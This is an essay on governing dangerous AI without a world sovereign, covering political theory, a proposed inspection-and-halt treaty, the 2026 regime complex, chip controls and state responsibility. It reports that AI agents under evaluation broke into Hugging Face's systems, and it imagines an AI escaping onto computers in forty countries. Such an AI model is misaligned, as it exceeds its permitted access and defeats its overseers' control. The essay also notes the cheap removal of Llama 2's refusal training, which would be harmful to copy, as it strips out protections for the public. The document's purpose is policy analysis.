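Rulers also need other people to carry out their orders. In October 1973 Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was demanding the tapes. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a replacement, who took the case to the Supreme Court and won.

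The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his own soldiers by their opinion. Hobbes's sovereign likewise can punish a disobedient soldier only if other soldiers obey him, and no second sovereign makes them. So Hobbes's remedy for anarchy depends on cooperation that nobody enforces from above, which he said people could not rely on. This is a better reply to him than any count of the rulings that presidents have obeyed. But several governments may not cooperate as dependably as one ruler's guards, who eat at his table and share his fate.

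### Whether law has to control

Daryl Levinson developed the comparison into a book, *Law for Leviathan* (2024). He argues that Hobbes was wrong to think that law could not bind a state, but right that such law could not work as ordinary law does, because no one can finally settle what its rules mean or force the state to obey them.

Hakimi (2025), in *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of the book, objects that Levinson only partly breaks with Hobbes. Levinson no longer insists that law is a sovereign's command, but he still thinks it works only if it makes people do what they would not otherwise do. By that test, law among states will always look inferior to law within them. Hakimi wants to separate authority from coercion. In this account, authority is an entitlement, granted by other people, to make decisions, and it lets everyone involved do more. When a judge jails a defendant, the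 bailiff's handcuffs are mainly what restrains the defendant. The judge's authority shows in the conduct of the bailiff, who accepts that the judge may decide whom to handcuff and can then do it openly, without looking like a kidnapper.

Hakimi's *Thinking Constructively About International Law* (2026) extends the criticism to international lawyers of nearly every school. *Verfassungsblog*, a website on constitutional law, published a debate about the article from late August to early September 2026. In one contribution, *Good-bye, Hobbes?* (2026), Doruk Erhan quotes the article's central complaint, that followers of Hobbes offer a false choice between "despotic control or an anarchic free-for-all". Erhan agrees that much law empowers people, but argues that they value it partly because its words have consequences, which ultimately depend on force. International judges know this, and sometimes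 avoid explosive cases for fear that governments will ignore their rulings.

In Verfassungsblog's *International Law Beyond Sovereignty* (2026), Veronika Bílková asks whom a victim can hold responsible if authority is spread among many actors. International law currently places most duties on states, which are at least easy to identify. Suppose an American company's model, running in a Malaysian data centre for a German customer, damaged a hospital in Kenya. Unless a treaty named one government as answerable, each would have a reason to blame the others.

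Hakimi argues in Verfassungsblog's *Thinking Constructively Together* (2026) that coercion without authority "can destroy the old order" but cannot create a new one. Hakimi's example is President Trump, whose military and economic power has not given him the authority to establish a new order in the Middle East. But Hakimi concedes that denying a leader authority might not stop him from "sowing destruction", and that coercion is sometimes necessary.

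For dangerous AI this is a large concession, because preventing a catastrophe requires control. A treaty that empowered a hundred governments would be little help if one developer ignored it. Hakimi's account is more useful for explaining how controls could operate from day to day. Inspectors get into a data centre because its owners, guards and engineers accept their right to enter, and a threat to bomb the building doesn't produce that acceptance.

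### Deudney's negarchy and Kant's league

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney describes an arrangement he calls negarchy. The parties bind one another through institutions designed to prevent both anarchy and hierarchy, where hierarchy means that one party or a higher authority rules the others. Each party gives up some independence, but no single party gains control of the others.

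Deudney's main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The founders feared that thirteen independent states would become a second Europe, with rival armies and frequent wars, but also that a strong central government would become a tyrant. So they divided power between the central government and the states, and among the branches of the central government. The states kept their own militias, and even in 1860 the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers.

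The American system lasted for more than seventy years and then, as Hobbes would have expected, ended in a civil war that killed over 600,000 people. The states could not agree about slavery, and the Supreme Court made the dispute worse in 1857 when it tried to settle part of it by ruling that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. Even while mutual restraint worked, enslaved people suffered under it, because for decades the bargain among the states protected slavery from interference. A pact among AI powers might likewise fail to protect people who had no part in making it.

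Deudney accepts more of Hobbes than most critics do. He argues that anarchy becomes intolerable when people are close enough to do one another great harm quickly, and that technology keeps extending the distance over which they can. Nuclear weapons have extended it to the whole planet, so states now need something better than anarchy. But a world government with nuclear weapons could be the worst tyranny in history. He concludes that states should bind one another worldwide, mainly through arms control far deeper than the superpowers ever attempted. If AI makes comparable destruction possible, the same reasoning applies to it.

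Immanuel Kant had proposed a looser arrangement in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), a league of free states with no power to coerce its members. It would end all war among them, whereas an ordinary peace treaty ends one war. Kant thought reason pointed towards a world republic, but he proposed the league as a substitute because states would not accept one. He also feared that a single empire over all nations would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Burles (2023), in *Kant's domestic analogy*, finds Kant ambivalent about whether states resemble individuals at all, and reads him as treating the European system of states as the beginning of a lawful condition that would spread across the earth.

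A league that relies on its members' good faith would offer little protection against a government tempted by a decisive advantage. Negarchy is stricter, since each party must let the others inspect its territory and sometimes stop its activities there. Kant's other conditions may still matter. He wanted every member to be a republic because citizens who must fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one, though an army of machines would remove part of that hesitation.

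### Shared keys to a data centre

For AI, a small negarchy might consist of six governments, including the American and Chinese, that each agreed to the following rules:

1. **Declaration.** Each member declares every data centre above a certain size, and chip makers report their sales, so that inspectors can compare the two lists.
2. **Inspection.** Any member may send inspectors to a declared site, or at short notice to a suspicious undeclared one.
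3. **Registration.** A developer registers any very large training run beforehand, with its safety tests, and may proceed unless members object.
4. **Halt.** If at least two of the other five members object, the run stops for thirty days. A longer halt needs three.
5. **Limits.** The members have no other power over one another, and all six are subject to the same rules.

Rival states have accepted mutual inspection before. Brazil and Argentina, which both once had secret nuclear programmes, have sent inspectors to each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s.

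The number of objections needed for a halt makes a large difference. Suppose each of the five other members recognises a dangerous run 80 per cent of the time, wrongly objects to a harmless one 10 per cent of the time, and judges independently.

| Objections needed | Dangerous runs halted | Harmless runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 41% |
| Two | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| Three | 94.2% | 0.9% |
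| All five | 32.8% | 0.001% |

If a single objection were enough to stop a training run, developers would face constant interruptions and their governments would soon leave. Requiring every government to object would let most dangerous runs continue. Requiring two objections looks like a reasonable compromise, although about one dangerous run in 150 would still get through. Governments also would not judge independently. Two close allies that always voted together would have the same power as a lone objector under the first rule, and could stop a competitor's work just before it finished.

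The scheme needs three kinds of verification. Inspectors must be confident that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. They must learn what the declared chips are doing without learning how to copy the model. And they must be sure that a halt would stop the chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors could check it against fingerprints from a sample of chips. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed fitting chips with a secure processor that would enforce rules several governments had approved, so that no single government could change the rules or lift a halt.

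Most of this has yet to be put into practice. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of checks, from security features in chips to staff interviews and whistleblower protection. They added that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat. By the end of 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time its signals take to reach the company's servers. The software can help find smuggled chips but does not reveal what they compute. The channel for reporting incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected, would give each side only the information the other chose to share.

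### Disputes, vetoes and obedient machines

Hobbes would ask who decides whether the rules apply. A government might claim that its new project is weather-forecasting research, or that it combines many training runs, each too small to require registration. In a constitutional state such questions can stay open for years while officials manage without an answer. The treaty could reduce the problem by treating any disputed project as registered until the members agreed otherwise. Some disputes would remain, including whether a member had broken the treaty so badly that the others could ignore it too. The American states had the same problem in 1861, and no clause in their constitution solved it.

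Vetoes can also paralyse a government. In the Polish parliament of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, any single deputy could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments bribed deputies to do so, and in the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one session passed any laws. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 its neighbours had finished dividing up the country.

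The treaty partly avoids this trap because its veto can stop dangerous work but not protect it, so a halt can still begin when the members quarrel. Some emergencies, however, require more than a halt. If an AI system had escaped onto computers in forty countries, or a state outside the treaty were training something dangerous, the members would have to agree on a response, and a divided group might agree too late. They could authorise some responses in advance, such as cutting off a data centre's power or network connections. A single ruler would still respond faster to an unforeseen emergency, but could also more quickly make a mistake that nobody could stop.

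Law without a higher ruler depends on people who might refuse a ruler's orders, so automation threatens it. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members pushed their way in and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag them out, and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon backed down about six hours after his declaration. Drones that obeyed him might have cleared the building before the vote.

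A ruler with an AI army would no longer need to persuade soldiers to follow him. Governments could try to rebuild that check in software, for example by requiring approval from a court or legislature before military AI could act inside the country. That would be another system of shared keys, and someone would have to make sure the executive could not secretly rewrite it.

The same objection also applies to a single power over AI. Hobbes's sovereign could do only what his soldiers were willing to carry out, and he could lose them if he stopped protecting people. A world sovereign with automated forces would face neither limit. Automation would make restraint among several governments less reliable, and it would also make a bad world government much harder to remove.

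## The many overlapping rules for AI

No group of governments has yet agreed to let its members halt one another's AI training runs. Governments have instead produced many smaller arrangements, including expert panels, treaties, summits, testing institutes and national laws, with no authority above them all. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to databases of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 related standards, and reports that companies are unsure which to follow. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes much the same situation as polycentric governance in Elinor Ostrom's sense, meaning many decision-making centres and no final authority. If Gasser's description is right, an order without a sovereign may already exist for AI.

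### Regime complexes

In the study of world politics, a regime is a set of agreed rules and the bodies that run them. In 2004, Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* introduced the term "regime complex" for "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Its example was the ownership of plant genes. For centuries anyone could take a cutting and breed from it. Then seed companies wanted patents on the plants they had improved, and countries rich in wild plants wanted payment for the originals. Five international arrangements came to cover parts of the subject, one each on breeders' rights, farming, seed banks, trade and biodiversity. They had different members, and there was no agreement on which would prevail if two conflicted.

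Raustiala and Victor expected negotiators in this position to take each issue to the body most likely to favour them, which scholars call forum shopping. They also expected negotiators to avoid open contradictions by writing vague rules and leaving the details to later practice. Both habits are common in AI governance.

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, describe regime complexes as falling between one integrated regime and a scatter of unconnected bodies. They argue that a complex can work better than any single treaty governments would realistically accept. The UN's scheme for crediting emission cuts in poorer countries had a near monopoly, and governments found it very hard to reform, even though studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of its credits did not represent real cuts. Some studies also found that a treaty protecting the ozone layer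 had done more to limit global warming than the Kyoto Protocol, which governments had written for that purpose.

Keohane and Victor admit that a complex can also produce deadlock or a race to the bottom. They propose judging a complex by its coherence, accountability, effectiveness, clarity, durability and fit with scientific knowledge. To form an order able to contain dangerous AI, overlapping bodies must meet four more specific demands, without which they are merely fragmented. They must adjust to one another, someone must monitor conduct, someone must be able to correct a breach, and the rules must cover the main dangers.

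### The pieces in December 2026

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts must write reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The Dialogue lasts up to two days, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes it as a discussion forum that produces summaries by its chairs. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

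The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects voluntary reports from companies on how they follow the code. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but G7 leaders did not mention it in their statements the next month.

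The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may also join. Those that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban some uses. The convention largely exempts national security.

The EU AI Act is the broadest binding law. It has applied in stages since 2025, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 changed the timetable, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Duties for "high-risk" AI now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish its work. The amendments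 also added bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says they expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU's regulator for the most general models.

The delay matters less for catastrophic risk than it might seem. The standalone "high-risk" category covers systems such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. A separate part of the law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

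Governments have also held four large summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The title changed from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" and then "AI Impact Summit", and the subjects broadened. In New Delhi, ministers from the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD, met alongside the summit and restated their aim of "human-centric" AI (GPAI (2026)). The summits' declarations are not binding, though the companies promised at Seoul to publish their limits on risk.

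After Bletchley, several governments set up institutes to test advanced models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. The American institute has agreements to test models from five developers before release, and a presidential order of June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of early access. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

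Three American states have gone further. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

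China's 2023 rules require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to register with the authorities and, in many cases, pass a security assessment. In July 2026, the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai, which is not a law, urged leading AI companies to develop advanced systems "with prudence" and keep AI under human control.

Weapons have a separate process. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will bind them.

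### Applying the test

The table shows who checks compliance with each arrangement, what happens after a breach, and whether the arrangement covers military AI and unreleased models.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Sanction | Military AI | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | Nobody; the panel reviews research | None | No | Only as a subject of study |
| G7 and OECD reporting | Companies report on themselves | None | No | If companies choose |
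| Council of Europe convention | Member states report to a conference | Left to national law | No | Mostly not |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and national regulators | Fines, withdrawal from the market | No | Partly |
| Summits | Nobody | None | No | Through companies' promises |
| Testing institutes | The institutes, usually by consent | None | No | Some |
| US early-access order | Federal agencies, by consent | None | Separate rules | By consent |
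| California, New York and Illinois | State officials; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Fines | No | Partly |
| Chinese rules | State regulators | Fines, suspension of a service | No | Mostly not |
| UN weapons talks | Nobody yet | None yet | Autonomous weapons only | No |

Monitoring is the strongest of the four, at least for published information. The UN panel, the institutes and the companies' own reports now give governments more shared evidence than they had in 2023. But the panel only reviews existing research and has no right to inspect a laboratory. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel also warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence about a danger is clear.

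An incident in the summer of 2026 shows both the value and the limits of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By 21 September the panel had published a brief on the incident. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel found that the end of the incident was no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents, particularly more capable ones. It also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

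Governments everywhere could learn from this brief within months, an achievement for a panel that issued its first report in July. But the panel could not have ordered OpenAI to change its tests. European and Chinese rules mostly apply once a company offers a model to others, and these agents were still being evaluated. California's law also covers internal use. It requires large developers to regularly send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, but the developers write those summaries themselves.

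The sanctions vary widely. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine is always less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002 per cent. Under the EU AI Act, the same developer could owe up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion, and the European Commission could order it to withdraw the model from the European market. These are serious penalties for selling a dangerous model, but they do not stop a company from training one in Texas and using it privately.

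Military AI is the widest gap. The General Assembly limited the panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI, while its *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* excludes civilian AI. This division makes sense for a drone or a medical chatbot, but less for a general model that can find flaws in software, since a bank could use the model to repair its network and an army could use it to attack one. California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activities of the federal government.

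Coverage also depends heavily on the United States and China. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Rules adopted by all other countries would directly govern about a tenth of that capacity. The EU can influence American companies by setting conditions for access to European customers, but this doesn't work on military projects or developers willing to forgo those customers.

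### Learning from California

The best example of centres adjusting to one another comes from the American states. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in the law it passed that September. Defenders of overlapping authority predict this kind of recovery, in which one government revives part of a policy that another has dropped.

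New York's legislature had by then passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that followed California's approach and cut the maximum to $1 million, but kept New York's 72-hour deadline. A developer covered by both laws will probably prepare for the shorter deadline. Illinois then added outside audits. Tanner and colleagues report that California and New York officials have also worked together on defining AI incidents, so that reports from the two states can be compared.

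The states copied one another, corrected weak points and tried different rules, much as in the polycentric governance the Ostroms described. Bargaining also weakened New York's law by cutting its fines tenfold, which made it easier for developers to ignore. The states share courts and a national market under a federal government that could override them, so they are not in anarchy. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

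Gasser sees similar learning between countries, which he calls "cross-pollination". Lawmakers meet at conferences, compare drafts and borrow ideas, and members of the US Congress have spoken with one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act. The easiest rules to borrow are those that demand little of a government, such as a definition of an "incident". A limit on training the most powerful models is harder to borrow because a government would have to give something up.

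### Export controls and rival clubs

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, mainly to slow China's development of military AI. It has extended the controls several times, most recently in November 2026 to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed controlling exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and AI agents. Its draft exempted technology that was already public.

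Chip controls are the most forceful of these measures because developers cannot train the strongest models without large numbers of chips. But they are not sanctions in Ostrom's sense, which follow a breach and end when the offender complies. The controls depend on a country's identity and military ambitions. A Chinese developer cannot regain access to American chips by testing its models more carefully, and an American ally does not lose access because its developers are careless, so the controls do little to encourage safe conduct.

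The American controls also make cooperation harder. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, report that a Chinese delegate made this complaint at the first UN Security Council meeting on AI, in July 2023. The complaint served China's interests, but the problem is real. A government that expects its rival to use every dependency against it will try to make its own chips, and a later agreement to limit chips would then have fewer dependencies to rely on. By slowing China's programme, the controls might give both countries more time to make AI safe, but that depends on whether the leading country uses the time for safety, which the controls do not require.

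The rivalry extends to new institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. Participants in a Brookings Institution discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it offered few clear commitments. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories after its June summit. Several people in the discussion questioned what Pax Silica could offer its members, many of whom wanted assurance of continued access to American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

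Both organisations may bring useful investment to their members. But within the regime complex, they also give governments two places to discuss AI without the main rival present, a form of forum shopping by countries powerful enough to create their own forums.

### One centre or a network

In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether AI governance should have a central international body. Drawing on the history of other international regimes, they argued that a central body could carry more political weight, spare poorer countries the expense of attending many meetings, and stop countries from taking issues to whichever forum suited them best. But governments might take years to create it, and it might not keep up with the technology. It would also have to choose between strict rules that few countries would accept and weak ones that many would. They thought a central body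 could be better or worse than fragmentation, depending on how well it was designed, and recommended watching whether the separate bodies learned to coordinate.

Roberts and colleagues answered four years later that AI had a "weak regime complex", whose bodies had some links but mostly worked separately. They opposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They argued that AI affects too many subjects for one mandate and has no physical bottleneck comparable to uranium. Companies would also have strong commercial reasons to capture a central regulator. They proposed strengthening the existing bodies instead, by aligning their goals, sharing information and building up a common source of expertise. They suggested the OECD as a stopgap source of that expertise.

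Events have supported part of this advice. The UN panel now provides some of the shared expertise they wanted, without an all-powerful agency. Their point about bottlenecks is weaker, because the chip controls work by exploiting a bottleneck, though that bottleneck may not last. They also conceded that so few actors can build advanced AI that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the key risks, which favours neither a world agency nor a large network.

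Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, make a more confident case for governing AI through many centres. They compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central government and reroutes data when a connection fails. Similarly, if one AI forum stalls, others can continue, and governments can learn from failed experiments. They add that no single government or body could understand such a varied and fast-moving technology.

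But internet standards are largely self-enforcing, because a network that rejects the common protocols cuts itself off from everyone else. A country that rejects a limit on dangerous AI may instead gain an advantage over those that accept it. The internet is therefore a good model for sharing test methods, which are more useful when others use them too, but a poor one for restraint. Kerry and colleagues note that engineers had to add security to the internet after its weaknesses became clear. Nobody could count on adding safeguards after a pathogen had been released or an AI system was out of control.

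*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, draws on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies. Turbov expected a split along geopolitical lines but found the bodies converging on goals for AI governance, including accountability, data protection and security cooperation. Their methods differ. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC stresses having human officials approve decisions, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN stresses telling people when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov argues that countries can recognise each other's rules as equivalent without making them identical. The result would be "distributed resilience", in which other routes stay open when politics blocks one.

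This is sensible where each country's rules mainly protect its own residents. If Singapore and France explain automated decisions differently, neither endangers the other. But agreement on paper is weak evidence of conduct, and the shared priorities Turbov lists do not include limits on the most capable models. Releasing such models is a weakest-link problem, so a lax rule could not count as equivalent to a strict one.

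Turbov's strongest point is about misuse. As capable AI spreads to ordinary computers, small groups can threaten countries that have never tried to build advanced models. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not expose those groups. Governments will need police, regulators and security experts in many countries who already know one another. The overlapping bodies can help build those relationships even when their formal rules are weak.

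In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) is more cautious about the network's breadth. Companies and campaigners attend the meetings, but governments set the agenda, negotiate the commitments and decide whether to carry them out. Only a few governments take part continuously in the most important forums. Participants also want different things. In consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The chairs' summary reflects the governments' priority. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the benefits of AI for development and the gaps in computing power and skills among the points on which views were converging.

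The network may also be less durable than its size suggests. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, and the General Assembly will review the arrangement in 2027. But the American states show that one government can take over work another has abandoned, depending on the work. California can require a safety report but cannot negotiate an inspection treaty with China.

Keohane and Victor advised comparing a regime complex with a central body that governments might actually create. For AI, that comparison favours the regime complex. The United States opposes global regulation of AI, so a world agency founded now would probably have few powers over the country with most of the computing capacity. Adding more forums would not fix that either. The most important gap in the rules concerns what American and Chinese developers do before release and in military projects. Closing it would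 take commitments from both governments that go well beyond their new channel for reporting incidents.

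## Reaching the firms and individuals who build or misuse AI

International agreements bind governments, but companies build AI and individuals can misuse it. A treaty reaches a company or a lone attacker only when a government enacts it as domestic law and enforces it. Bull assumed this arrangement in his account of international society, whose members are states. He counted a community as a state only if it had a government that claimed sovereignty over a territory and its people.

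The reply to the Leviathan argument therefore concedes a good deal to Hobbes, because it rejects a world monopoly of force but relies on nearly two hundred national ones. This position is consistent, but it makes everyone's safety depend on how well each government controls its own residents. More control at home can also make governments more dangerous to each other. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

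### A state's duty to its neighbours

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The American and Canadian governments took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It held Canada responsible for the company's conduct and limited what the smelter could emit.

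Albania was less cooperative. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines, because it watched the channel closely, and should have warned the ships. The court did not find that Albania had laid them. Albania refused to pay compensation, and the two countries settled only in the 1990s.

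Under the rules that UN legal experts set out in 2001, a state is not normally responsible for what private people do unless it directs or adopts their conduct. It is responsible for its own lack of due diligence, the standard that the *Alabama* arbitrators applied to Britain. In 2015 a group of governments at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let people use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. In practice, Russia for years did little to stop gangs that locked up the computers of foreign companies and hospitals for ransom. It arrested members of one gang in January 2022, after American pressure, but cooperation with the United States stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

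With AI, this duty could encourage governments to avoid learning what their developers are doing so that they can plead ignorance. The Corfu judgment partly limits this excuse, since a court may infer that a government knew. That inference was easy for mines in a narrow channel under Albanian guns, but it would be much harder for a model inside a company's data centre.

### Treaties that require criminal laws

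Some treaties oblige governments to ban specific activities. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires each member to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons anywhere on its territory. Nearly every state has joined, but many members have never passed all the laws needed to carry it out. The convention also has no inspectors, because talks on verification collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

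A gap in the law can leave people free to make deadly weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain. The cult then killed people with the nerve gas sarin in 1994 and again on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Japan's parliament did not make it a crime to produce sarin until the following month.

The Security Council went further in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Resolution 1540 requires every state, whether or not it has signed any treaty, to outlaw private dealings in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control the materials for making them. States report to a committee, which cannot inspect or punish them but records gaps and arranges help for governments that ask for it.

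Malaysia shows why the resolution was needed and how limited its force is. A Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, and the police found that it had broken no Malaysian law. Malaysia passed a law controlling such exports in 2010, six years after the resolution and under strong American pressure. All but a handful of the UN's members have now reported to the committee at least once, but the reports list countries' laws and give little information about whether anyone enforces them.

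### Pirates and money launderers

Suppressing piracy is the oldest case of states acting together against private violence. On the high seas, where no state is sovereign, any state may seize a pirate ship and try its crew, but none is obliged to. In 2011 a UN adviser reported that navies off Somalia were releasing more than nine in ten of the pirates they caught, because few governments wanted to try them.

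Attacks by Somali pirates nevertheless fell from 237 in 2011 to 15 in 2013, according to the International Maritime Bureau. Warships from rival powers, including the United States and China, patrolled the same waters. Kenya and the Seychelles agreed to hold trials, and shipowners put armed guards on board. This was order without a world sovereign, but it depended on shipowners being able to defend themselves and on the remaining attacks being bearable for everyone. Piracy returned to the area in late 2023.

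Banks posed a different problem, because money launderers use them in countries whose governments may not care about stopping them. In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force, which writes standards and sends experts from other member countries to judge how well each government applies them. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses and a shorter "black list". It cannot fine anyone, but being listed hurts a country because banks elsewhere treat customers from there as risky. A 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its output.

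Governments respond to this pressure. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, and in those years its courts imprisoned Hafiz Saeed, whom India accuses of planning the 2008 attacks on Mumbai. By 2022 the task force judged that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier. The pressure has been much less effective against crime itself. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized about 0.2 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

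### Chips as a hold over developers

The Financial Action Task Force is the best of these approaches for AI companies, because it works through firms that want to keep doing business. Visiting experts could examine whether each government licenses its most capable developers, tests their models and investigates accidents. Chip makers and cloud companies would then refuse large orders from countries that failed the review. Resolution 1540 fits misuse better, since every country needs laws against using AI to make weapons. Piracy law is a poor guide for companies because they operate on some government's territory.

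Banks obey the Financial Action Task Force's standards because they need access to dollars and to other banks. The nearest equivalent for AI is access to advanced chips. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that governments can use computing power to regulate AI because it has four features that data and ideas lack: large data centres are visible, suppliers can refuse a customer, officials can count chips, and very few companies make them.

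This hold is weaker than the one on banks, however, because a bank needs its foreign partners every day, while a company that has bought its chips can use them for years. Governments could keep their hold by steering developers towards rented chips, which the owner can switch off. Smuggling is also a problem. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

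Controls on chips become less effective as training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous model takes 50,000 chips to train today. If that pace continued, it would take about 1,600 of the same chips after 40 months and about 50 after 80 months. Inspectors can find 50,000 chips but might miss 50, which would fit in a small office. Controlling chips could therefore give governments several years to prepare, after which they would need another way to restrain developers.

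The states that control the chip supply would also be judging their own conduct. The United States and a few allies could deny chips to a careless government elsewhere, but nobody could easily deny them to the United States.

### Weights that anyone can copy

Chip controls mostly concern training. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so once a developer publishes a model's weights, a small group can use it on rented or second-hand machines. The developer cannot correct a fault in the copies, see who is using them or take them back.

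Safeguards built into an openly released model are easy to remove. In 2023 researchers spent less than $200 on computing to undo most of the training that made one of Meta's openly released Llama 2 models refuse harmful requests. A licence that forbids weapons work would not deter someone planning a massacre either.

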